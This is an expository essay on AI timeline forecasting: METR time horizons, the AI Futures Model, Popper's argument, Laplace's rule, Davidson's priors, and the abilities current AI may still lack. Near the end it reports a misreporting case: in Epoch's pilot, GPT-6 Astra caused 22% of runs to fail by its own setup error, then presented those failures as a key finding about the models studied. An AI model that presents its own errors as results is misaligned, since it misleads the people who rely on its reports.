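In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a one-month horizon around mid-2029. Their 80% confidence interval began in mid-2028, but they said it could come as early as the start of 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. At the recent rate, AI would reach it in about September 2027. Even if growth fell back to the original rate now, AI would reach it by mid-2028.

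The threshold seems to matter little in this calculation. At the recent rate, AI would be able to do a career's work only 19 months after it could do a year's. But all four thresholds are well beyond the longest horizon METR has measured, and the calculation assumes that the horizon will take no longer to double from one year to two than from one hour to two.

### What horizon would be enough?

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their threshold for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would be better than humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI with this horizon might be able to learn a job as a new employee does. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that such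 an AI would transform society even if it succeeded only half the time. Their forecast was for software tasks, though, while Ngo was writing about tasks in general.

The AI Futures Project uses a more specific milestone, the "automated coder", which is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. At that rate, the lower horizon is reached 1.6 doublings, or about six months, sooner. Together with newer data, these changes moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

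Kokotajlo's threshold refers to the 80% horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five. In the 2025 data, this was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a one-year threshold at 80% is equivalent to about five years at 50%. That adds roughly 2.3 doublings to the forecast, or eight months at the recent rate. The 80% horizon is also harder to measure. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) points out that an AI's 80% horizon can therefore get shorter when the AI improves at very hard tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves can double the estimated 80% horizon.

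#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model uses the horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, rather than extending the horizon over time to get a date. It then calculates when developers will have that much compute.

As a rough example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it doubles about every 3.6 months. That is the same as METR's latest doubling time for the horizon, so each doubling of effective compute has recently come with one doubling of the horizon. If that continues, reaching 2,000 hours would take about 74 times today's effective compute, or 22 months of growth. If investors became cautious and growth slowed to fourfold a year, each doubling would take six months and the wait would be 37 months. A trend line fitted to release dates would not show the slowdown until it had already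 happened.

The method still needs a threshold, and by August Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon is enough for an AI to count as an automated coder. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but much of an engineer's work is finding out what colleagues need, remembering why the software looks as it does, and deciding what is worth building. An AI could therefore complete years-long tasks of METR's kind while a company still needed its engineers for the rest of their work.

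Another problem is that AGI could technically have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues note. If an AI can do any task that people can, however long it takes them, its success rate may never fall to 50%, and the curve would then have no point from which to read a horizon.

### Could the horizon grow faster than exponentially?

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so if AGI has an infinite horizon, the horizon's growth must become faster than exponential, or "superexponential", before AGI arrives. One argument for expecting this is that a person who can run a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, so later doublings may require less new ability than early ones did.

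Small changes in how long each doubling takes can move the forecast date a lot. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and every later one takes the same time, the horizon reaches a year in 22 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a year in 17 months and passes every finite length within 36 months. If each takes 10% longer, the horizon reaches a year in 29 months and never becomes infinite. Lifland and colleagues say that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend will be, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

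The past data do little to settle the disagreement. In 2025 an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a later analysis of the January 2026 data, finds that four reasonable growth curves fit the past equally well and give very different forecasts.

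The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, suggest why extrapolation is so difficult. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from 26 AI models' results on 228 tasks. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of length. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

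They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes the argument about superexponential growth more precise. If difficulty levels off again at some task length beyond a week, horizons will rise sharply when AI reaches that length, even if AI is improving no faster than before. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons will double more slowly. To find out, researchers would have to give people and AI many tasks that take weeks or months, and few people would want to do them.

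### Uplift and revenue

Because of these problems, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that the uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make engineers 20 times as fast. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028 for an automated coder.

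This threshold is easier to reason about than a horizon, since an uplift of 20 describes something the company wants. But the method loses much of that advantage because nobody has a good measurement of today's uplift. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April put it at about 4 on average. The calculation has the automated coder arriving in May 2029 if it starts from 1.2, and in September 2027 if it starts from 4.

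The forecasters were surprised and somewhat encouraged that task horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but they all feed into the same model of how effective compute grows. A mistake in that model would shift all the dates in the same direction.

Forecasters also disagree when they use the same model. In August, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, all assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. (They shortened their forecasts again in November.) They disagreed much more about how late it could arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Both had seen the same curves, so most of the forty-year gap must come from their own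 judgments about what the curves leave out.

### What METR has measured and what forecasters assume

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although people differ a great deal in how fast they work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% change would move the forecast date for a one-year horizon by only about two months.

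The horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's timings were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate would stay the same, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Even this error would shift the forecast date by only about four months, the time 1.2 doublings take at the recent rate.

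Other corrections would lengthen or shorten the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts makes them 28–47% longer. METR had estimated in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths could shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A more serious problem is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR measured, and the true growth rate would be faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

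A stable growth rate on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee the same rate on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work double as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap delays the forecast by about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections implied, and in that case METR's doubling time is the wrong one to use.

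Naam's comparison covers only four months, and he inferred the METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores instead of measuring them. Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the comparison tests the assumption that matters most when using METR's trend line to forecast the automation of research.

Forecasters have a well-measured growth rate for software tasks with checkable answers, up to a few working days long. To get a date, they have to assume that this growth will continue through several more doublings and carry over to messier work. They also choose the threshold largely by judgment. Raising the threshold from one-month tasks to three-year tasks delays the date by 19 months at the recent rate. If no finite task length is enough for transformative AI, extrapolating the trend can't give a date.

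## Why might a decisive discovery be impossible to foresee?

When a forecast depends on a discovery nobody has made yet, extending a curve cannot supply the date. The philosopher Karl Popper thought no other method could either, for purely logical reasons. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked "historicism", his name for the belief that scientific laws let us predict the future of society. Marxism was a main target. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that Popper had developed most of his criticisms by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He believed he had since found a refutation.

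### Popper's argument and the wheel

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets out Popper's argument in three steps. The growth of knowledge influences history, nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, and therefore nobody can predict the course of history. Popper's reason for the second step is that anyone who could predict tomorrow's knowledge would already have it today, so it would not be tomorrow's. He thought calculating machines have the same limit, because a machine can predict its own future results only by producing them, and by then it is too late for a prediction.

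Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, retold one of Popper's examples in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it amounted to inventing it.

MacIntyre applied this argument only to radically new concepts. This restriction rules out an obvious counterexample, flying machines, which people could imagine long before anyone built one because they only had to combine the familiar ideas of birds and machines. But it also makes the argument hard to use, because someone who thinks AI needs another discovery usually can't say whether it will be a radically new concept or a new combination of familiar ones.

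Mises Wire objects to Popper's argument on different grounds. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't have now, so it is true by definition that we don't have it, but this doesn't prove that there will be any. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know an answer they don't know. Mises Wire accepts that unexpected discoveries will probably continue to shape history, as they have before. But that conclusion rests on experience, which might also let us estimate how often such discoveries occur.

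### Content and date

Suppose the Stone Age forecaster had predicted that within ten years someone would find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four. This describes what the invention will do but not how it works. It might be a bad prediction, but it isn't contradictory, and the forecaster could make it without inventing the wheel. Mises Wire gives a real example: at the start of the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to make a television set.

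AGI is also defined by what it can do, so Popper's argument doesn't rule out predicting it. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* treats its eventual arrival as one of the rare predictable facts about the future, since people keep working on the problem, make some progress, and have human brains as proof that a solution exists. He doesn't think the date is predictable in the same way. Worrying that a laboratory accident might one day cause a pandemic is very different from forecasting that one will start in November 2019.

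Popper's argument rules out one common way of estimating when a discovery will happen. A builder can say when a bridge will be finished by listing the remaining jobs and adding up how long each one takes. If one of the jobs is a discovery whose content nobody knows, the forecaster can't list its steps or say how long they will take. The alternative is to estimate from how often similar discoveries happen, which works only if their timing has some regularity.

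### Simultaneous discovery

Discoveries that several people made independently are some evidence of regularity. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that an invention becomes close to inevitable once its ingredients exist and people want it, as the steamboat did once there were boats and steam engines. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases and suggested that even when only one person made a discovery, others had often been working on it and gave up when they read that somebody else had got there first.

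Simultaneous discovery suggests that the timing of a discovery depends on what the whole field knows and how many people are working on the problem. If it depended on a genius's private inspiration, two people would rarely have the same idea at about the same time. If timing does depend on the field, removing one researcher only slightly lowers the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of making a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

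Lists of multiple discoveries are weaker evidence than they look, though. Some duplicates would occur by chance. If 1,000 researchers each picked one of 1,000 available discoveries at random, about 370 discoveries would have one discoverer and about 260 would have two or more. Publication also shortens the time between duplicates, because most people stop searching for something once they have read about it. And we can't learn from these lists how many discoveries had only one discoverer and no rivals.

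If everyone else in the field together had a 5% chance of making a discovery in any given year, a second team would succeed within a year of the first only about one time in twenty. Frequent near-ties would mean that the yearly chance is much higher than 5% by the time the first team succeeds, presumably because the last thing the discovery required has recently become available.

A forecaster can't check whether everything needed for a discovery is in place without knowing what the discovery requires, and nobody knows that before it is made. In 1865 Gregor Mendel presented the laws of heredity to an audience that made little of them, and in 1900 three botanists announced much the same laws within months of each other. We can now say that biology was ready by 1900, but someone in 1890 who didn't know the laws would have had trouble saying what was still missing.

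### Why experts may see no warning

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even the people about to make a breakthrough often think it is far away. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was similarly doubtful about a nuclear chain reaction three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that people who say "fifty years" usually mean "I don't see how to do it", and that they can feel this way whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

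The title of Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to an experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AGI, because people could argue about every sign that it was close.

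Yudkowsky gave several reasons to distrust experts who say AGI is far off. He argued that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. Experts also judge difficulty by today's tools, even though a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week most of what the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. At one conference, most members of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far away. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80–90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. He concluded that the panel had not based its long forecasts on any model of future progress.

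Yudkowsky's survey evidence is less convincing. Researchers in 2016 thought machines had an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but those asked about every *occupation* said 121 years. He took the gap as a sign that they were not really estimating anything. Commenters pointed out that the second group had first given dates for several particular occupations, and may have chosen a late date for all of them to stay consistent. The answers still depended far too much on the wording, but the researchers may have been making real estimates.

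Another commenter made the best objection to the historical examples. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls. That expectation is still right just before the 1 comes up, so being badly surprised doesn't show that they made a mistake.

The same goes for Wright. An inventor who expects a fifty-year wait, and thinks success is equally likely each year, is giving it a 2% chance per year, or about 4% over the next two years. Out of 100 such forecasts, about four should look as wrong as Wright's even if every forecaster reasoned perfectly. We can't learn whether the true figure is four in 100 or forty from two famous cases that were picked because the breakthrough came soon. We would need expert forecasts made before anyone knew the outcomes, including forecasts about inventions that were in fact fifty years away.

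The objection weakens Yudkowsky's case against the experts more than it weakens his conclusion. On either account, a forecast of fifty years does not guarantee that nothing will happen in the next two. But the die analogy exaggerates how ignorant people are. Yudkowsky notes that three months before the first chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought it was distant, because by then he could see how to do it. People inside the leading project can see the discovery becoming more likely near the end.

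Yudkowsky also expected that researchers would not feel able to say AGI was ten years away until very shortly before it arrived. By October 2026, Hassabis was publicly saying it was two to three years away. Either AGI is close, or researchers lost their reluctance earlier than Yudkowsky expected.

### Forecasting an event with no trend

A twenty-sided die gives a 5% chance on every roll. If a discovery has the same chance every year, the chance of still waiting after t years is 0.95^t, and the median wait is the t at which this falls to one half:

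t = ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) = 13.5 years

The mean wait is 20 years, longer than the median of 13.5, because a few waits are very long. Someone who has already waited ten or even fifty years still faces a median wait of another 13.5 years.

But unlike the odds of a die roll, the hazard rate for AGI is unknown. If it had been 5% a year since AI research began in 1956, the chance of 70 years without AGI would have been less than 3%. So the long wait is evidence that the rate has been lower than that, at least for most of the period.

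The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to learn from a run of identical results. He asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past n days. If the person starts out thinking every daily chance of sunrise from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is (n + 1) / (n + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

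For AGI the repeated result is failure, so the chance of success next year is 1 / (n + 2). After 70 years of failure, that is 1 in 72. The chance of at least one success in the next m years is

m / (n + 1 + m)

which reaches one half when m is 71. The median wait is therefore 71 years. Ten years later, if AGI still has not arrived, it will be 81. Under Laplace's rule each year of waiting adds a year to the median wait, whereas on a steady trend with a known threshold it takes a year off.

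### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied Laplace's rule to AGI and then rejected the answer. He wanted a reasonable starting estimate, before any judgment about how close AI has come. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learned only how much research time and computing power had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

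Using Laplace's rule in 1956, this person would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Anyone who knows how ambitious research projects usually go would reject those figures. The result also depends on the length of each attempt, or "trial". The ten-year chance is 83% if a trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if it lasts a month.

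Davidson kept the method but replaced the 50% with a more sensible first guess. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance for the next one is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v measures how firmly the person holds the first guess. Fifty failures would lower a first guess of 1 in 100 to 1 in 600 if v is 0.1, but only to 1 in 105 if v is 10. Davidson thought the first change much too large and the second much too small, and mostly used a v of 1, which gives 1 in 150.

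N matters most, and he chose it by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. He put the most trust in the comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. This suggested a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, or a 25% chance of success within a century. Famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year, but he doubted that AGI was much like a conjecture. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he thought the chance should be below 1 in 130. He considered all these arguments weak, and settled on 1 in 300 with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

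This calculation gives a 4% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Ignoring the 64 years of failure before 2020 would raise that only to 5%. A few decades without AGI should barely change the estimate of someone who already expected it to take centuries. In this framework, very low estimates have to come mainly from assuming, before any attempts were made, that AGI would be extremely hard to develop.

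### What counts as a trial?

So far each calendar year has counted as one trial, which treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same as 2026. Evidence on simultaneous discovery suggests this is wrong, because more people working on a problem should make success more likely.

Davidson therefore tried counting a trial each time the total research effort so far grew by 1%. He set the chance of AGI per trial so that the answer would match the calendar version if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, as American research as a whole did from 1930 to 2014. He estimated from the number of published papers that AI research had instead grown by about 11% a year. That gives about two and a half times as many trials per year and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

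He also treated each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run as a trial. Using Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, he judged that doubling the total research effort was equivalent to about five doublings of compute. He considered two cases for spending on the largest run in 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. He also gave some weight to the possibility that serious attempts at AGI only became possible around 2000, when enough computing power became affordable. With trials defined this way, his central estimate was 15%.

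He combined all three counts, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave chances from 1% to 18% by 2036.

Training compute has since grown much faster than his cautious case assumed. That case has it rising about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036, but at the measured rate of 3.6-fold a year, the same increase takes six years and would have happened by 2026. The table extends his three counts to the end of 2026, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and all trials starting in 1956. It assumes that research effort keeps growing by 11% a year and that compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

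| What counts as a trial | Trials for an even chance, from the start | Failed trials by the end of 2026 | Trials from 2027 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 299 | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 1% more research effort | 1,270 | 730 | 105 | 5% |
| 1% more training compute | 6,300 | 4,900 | 1,290 | 10% |

The chance in the last column is the number of coming trials divided by the sum of the three numbers in its row. All three rows use the same initial estimate of how hard AGI is. The chance in the last row is four times that in the first only because compute is growing so fast. If compute grew just 1.4-fold a year, there would be about 340 trials by 2036 instead of 1,290, and the chance would fall to 3%. If compute stopped growing, the model would put the chance at zero.

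Carl Shulman argues that new methods tend to follow new hardware. If he is right, forecasting a breakthrough also depends on the trend in computing power, so people who expect transformative AI to come from a breakthrough should care about the same curves as people who expect it when a trend crosses a threshold.

A discovery that becomes possible at random as compute grows can lead to exactly the same forecast as a fixed threshold that nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes Davidson's model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are attempts that either succeed or fail. A reader commenting on it at LessWrong called the approach useless, because there is no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. Davidson, who doesn't think that research literally consists of separate attempts, argues that what matters is the probability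 the model gives to each total amount of effort or compute that AGI might require. When the model uses compute, these are the probabilities of different values of the threshold, K.

### How much the method leaves out

The isolated person in Davidson's 2021 method never sees what AI can do. Davidson acknowledged that for some people this is the most important evidence. He thought at the time that leaving it out made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. By late 2026, leaving it out probably makes them too low. An AI that can do several days of a programmer's work is a reason to raise the estimate, but the method can't take it into account. Davidson's 2023 model, which estimates how far AI has to go, has a median of 2043, while the 2021 method gives only a 20% chance by 2100.

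The method is more useful for checking a common argument from the breakthrough view, that AGI must be far away because it needs many separate discoveries. Davidson tested this by requiring several independent achievements while keeping the chance of completing all of them within a century at 25%. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two, and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing more achievements makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the 25% falls in the later ones. The model also leaves open how many of the hundred are already done, so it allows for the possibility that only one is left.

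Yudkowsky writes in his 2017 essay that after the next breakthrough, we still won't know how many more AGI needs. An argument that relies on AGI needing many discoveries works only if someone can show that several are still missing. If one discovery is missing and has a 5% chance of being made each year, the median wait is 13.5 years. With two such discoveries missing, the median wait is about 24 years if researchers can work on both at once, and about 33 if they can't start on the second until they have made the first.

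## What might current AI still lack?

In his January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Hassabis guessed that AGI needed one or two more big breakthroughs. Many other researchers think something is missing. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Of all the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

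The survey question was about current approaches in general, though people often quote the result as a verdict on language models. It is unclear whether "current approaches" included the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which were only months old at the time. The longest time horizon has since grown from about an hour to 27 hours. So the survey shows that doubts were common among researchers in early 2025, but not whether the same people would still have them or what they thought was missing. The best-known doubters disagree about what is missing.

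### Learning from experience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, point to continual learning as something current AI lacks. Hassabis also lists it as unsolved. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that developers freeze a model's weights (the parameters that store what it has learned) before releasing it.

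Patel reached his view after spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his show, as he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site in June. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away, and writing better instructions for the next beginner. A human assistant improves over months of practice and correction, but a frozen model starts over each time.

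Patel (2025) made another argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He noted that AI companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments, where models learn skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, and argued that this work would be pointless if AI that learns on the job as people do were close. *What are we scaling?* (2025), a summary of the essay's audio version, gives his estimate that human-level continual learning will take five to ten years. But a company might sensibly pay for both practice environments and work on continual learning, since nobody can be sure when such a learner will arrive and a skill trained into a model today earns money within months.

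Patel doesn't expect continual learning to arrive all at once. He compares it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that this could work, and developers have been improving it ever since.

Byrnes makes a narrower claim in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). A language model first learns to imitate, by predicting what the writer of a text would put next. To predict what someone would write after a year spent mastering a new field, a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce everything that the year of learning changed in the person's brain. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the result of that learning is to go through it, and that letting the model read more text at once wouldn't help. Developers could write a program that keeps updating the weights with new data, but then the learning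 would come from that program and not from imitation. Byrnes doubts that such a program could work, but his essay leaves the question open.

Byrnes would be proved wrong if a frozen model kept mastering new material for months, building on ideas that were never in its training data. Patel would be wrong if employers found that an AI improved as much over six months in a job as a new employee does. METR found a large gap between outside contractors and its own maintainers, which suggests how valuable such improvement can be.

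Some people at Anthropic expected a quick solution to continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That date now looks too early, as Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the missing ingredients.

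### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning but told him in November 2025 that the underlying problem is that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He imagined two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but Sutskever thinks today's models are more like the first.

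A 13-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words at most, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 150,000 times as many. The comparison is partly unfair, because evolution may have prepared the brain to learn some things quickly. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and walking, but people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and evolution could not have prepared them for those. According to auryth's *Beyond scaling*, Sutskever calls the present "the age of research". He guessed that AI that learns as well as people was 5 to 20 years away.

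If a model reached today's level after training on only as much text as a well-read adult has read, that would show he is wrong. Developers still train leading models on trillions of words. But there is strong evidence from 2026 that some models, once trained, can learn an unfamiliar task quickly.

### Adapting to novel problems

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a high score on familiar tasks may show only that the system was trained on many similar ones. In 2019 he published a set of colored-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that most people can solve without training. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers are little help. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger project, scored 5% in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88%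 when it used far more computation.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, uses small video games without instructions. Players must work out the goal and controls themselves, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

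The software company MindStudio points out that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved Astra's reasoning from one step to the next, while older models on the same chart ran under less favorable conditions. This difference makes the improvement over those models look larger than it was. It matters less for judging what Astra can do, because a commercial product can also preserve Astra's reasoning.

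After o3's result, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Saturating one benchmark doesn't meet that standard, and the ARC Prize team warned that it doesn't prove general intelligence. Still, ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than one. AI can now adapt to small, unfamiliar problems that give quick feedback, so a skeptic would have to argue that larger problems with slower feedback require something different.

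### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong starting point because learning to predict words does not give a system the internal model of the world that lets a cat plan a jump. He wants networks to learn mainly from video and other sensory data, and to predict the important features of what happens next rather than every pixel. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes. The total is about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

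LeCun has not given up on deep learning. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* contrasts him with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. LeCun's alternative has $1.03 billion in funding, according to auryth.

If a robot run by a language model learned housework or driving as quickly as a teenager, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed far more driving data than a person learning to drive gets. Most of the striking results of 2026 came from work done entirely on a computer, so they provide little evidence either way.

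The dispute may also become partly about terminology. Large AI companies already train models on images and video, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can generate a scene that a user explores for a few minutes. If such a system learned to run a robot well, LeCun could say it succeeded by learning a world model, while his critics could say it grew out of existing methods. The lack of a model of the physical world might not delay transformative AI anyway, if an AI that did all the desk work of science could help engineers build such a model.

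### Work that is hard to check

Today's models are noticeably worse at work that no computer can grade. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can check thousands of attempts at a program or a proof, but finding out whether a research plan was good can take a year.

METR's November 2026 tests included two tasks of this kind. No model produced anything useful on the evaluation-design task, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were "clearly below" it. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. METR's Matt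 Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR (2026) had seen similar weaknesses in June. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step up from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but in its November summary METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

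Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

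Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, and someone still has to find the mistakes, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is automated. An employer can hand over a task only when the results are reliably good enough, so AI's usefulness could rise suddenly even if its quality improves gradually. This has already happened with one task, making basic charts, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time.

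In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports Epoch's November results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard. But Fable 5.2 scored about 82%, compared with 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. So two models can look equally capable on benchmarks and still differ a great deal at ordinary office work.

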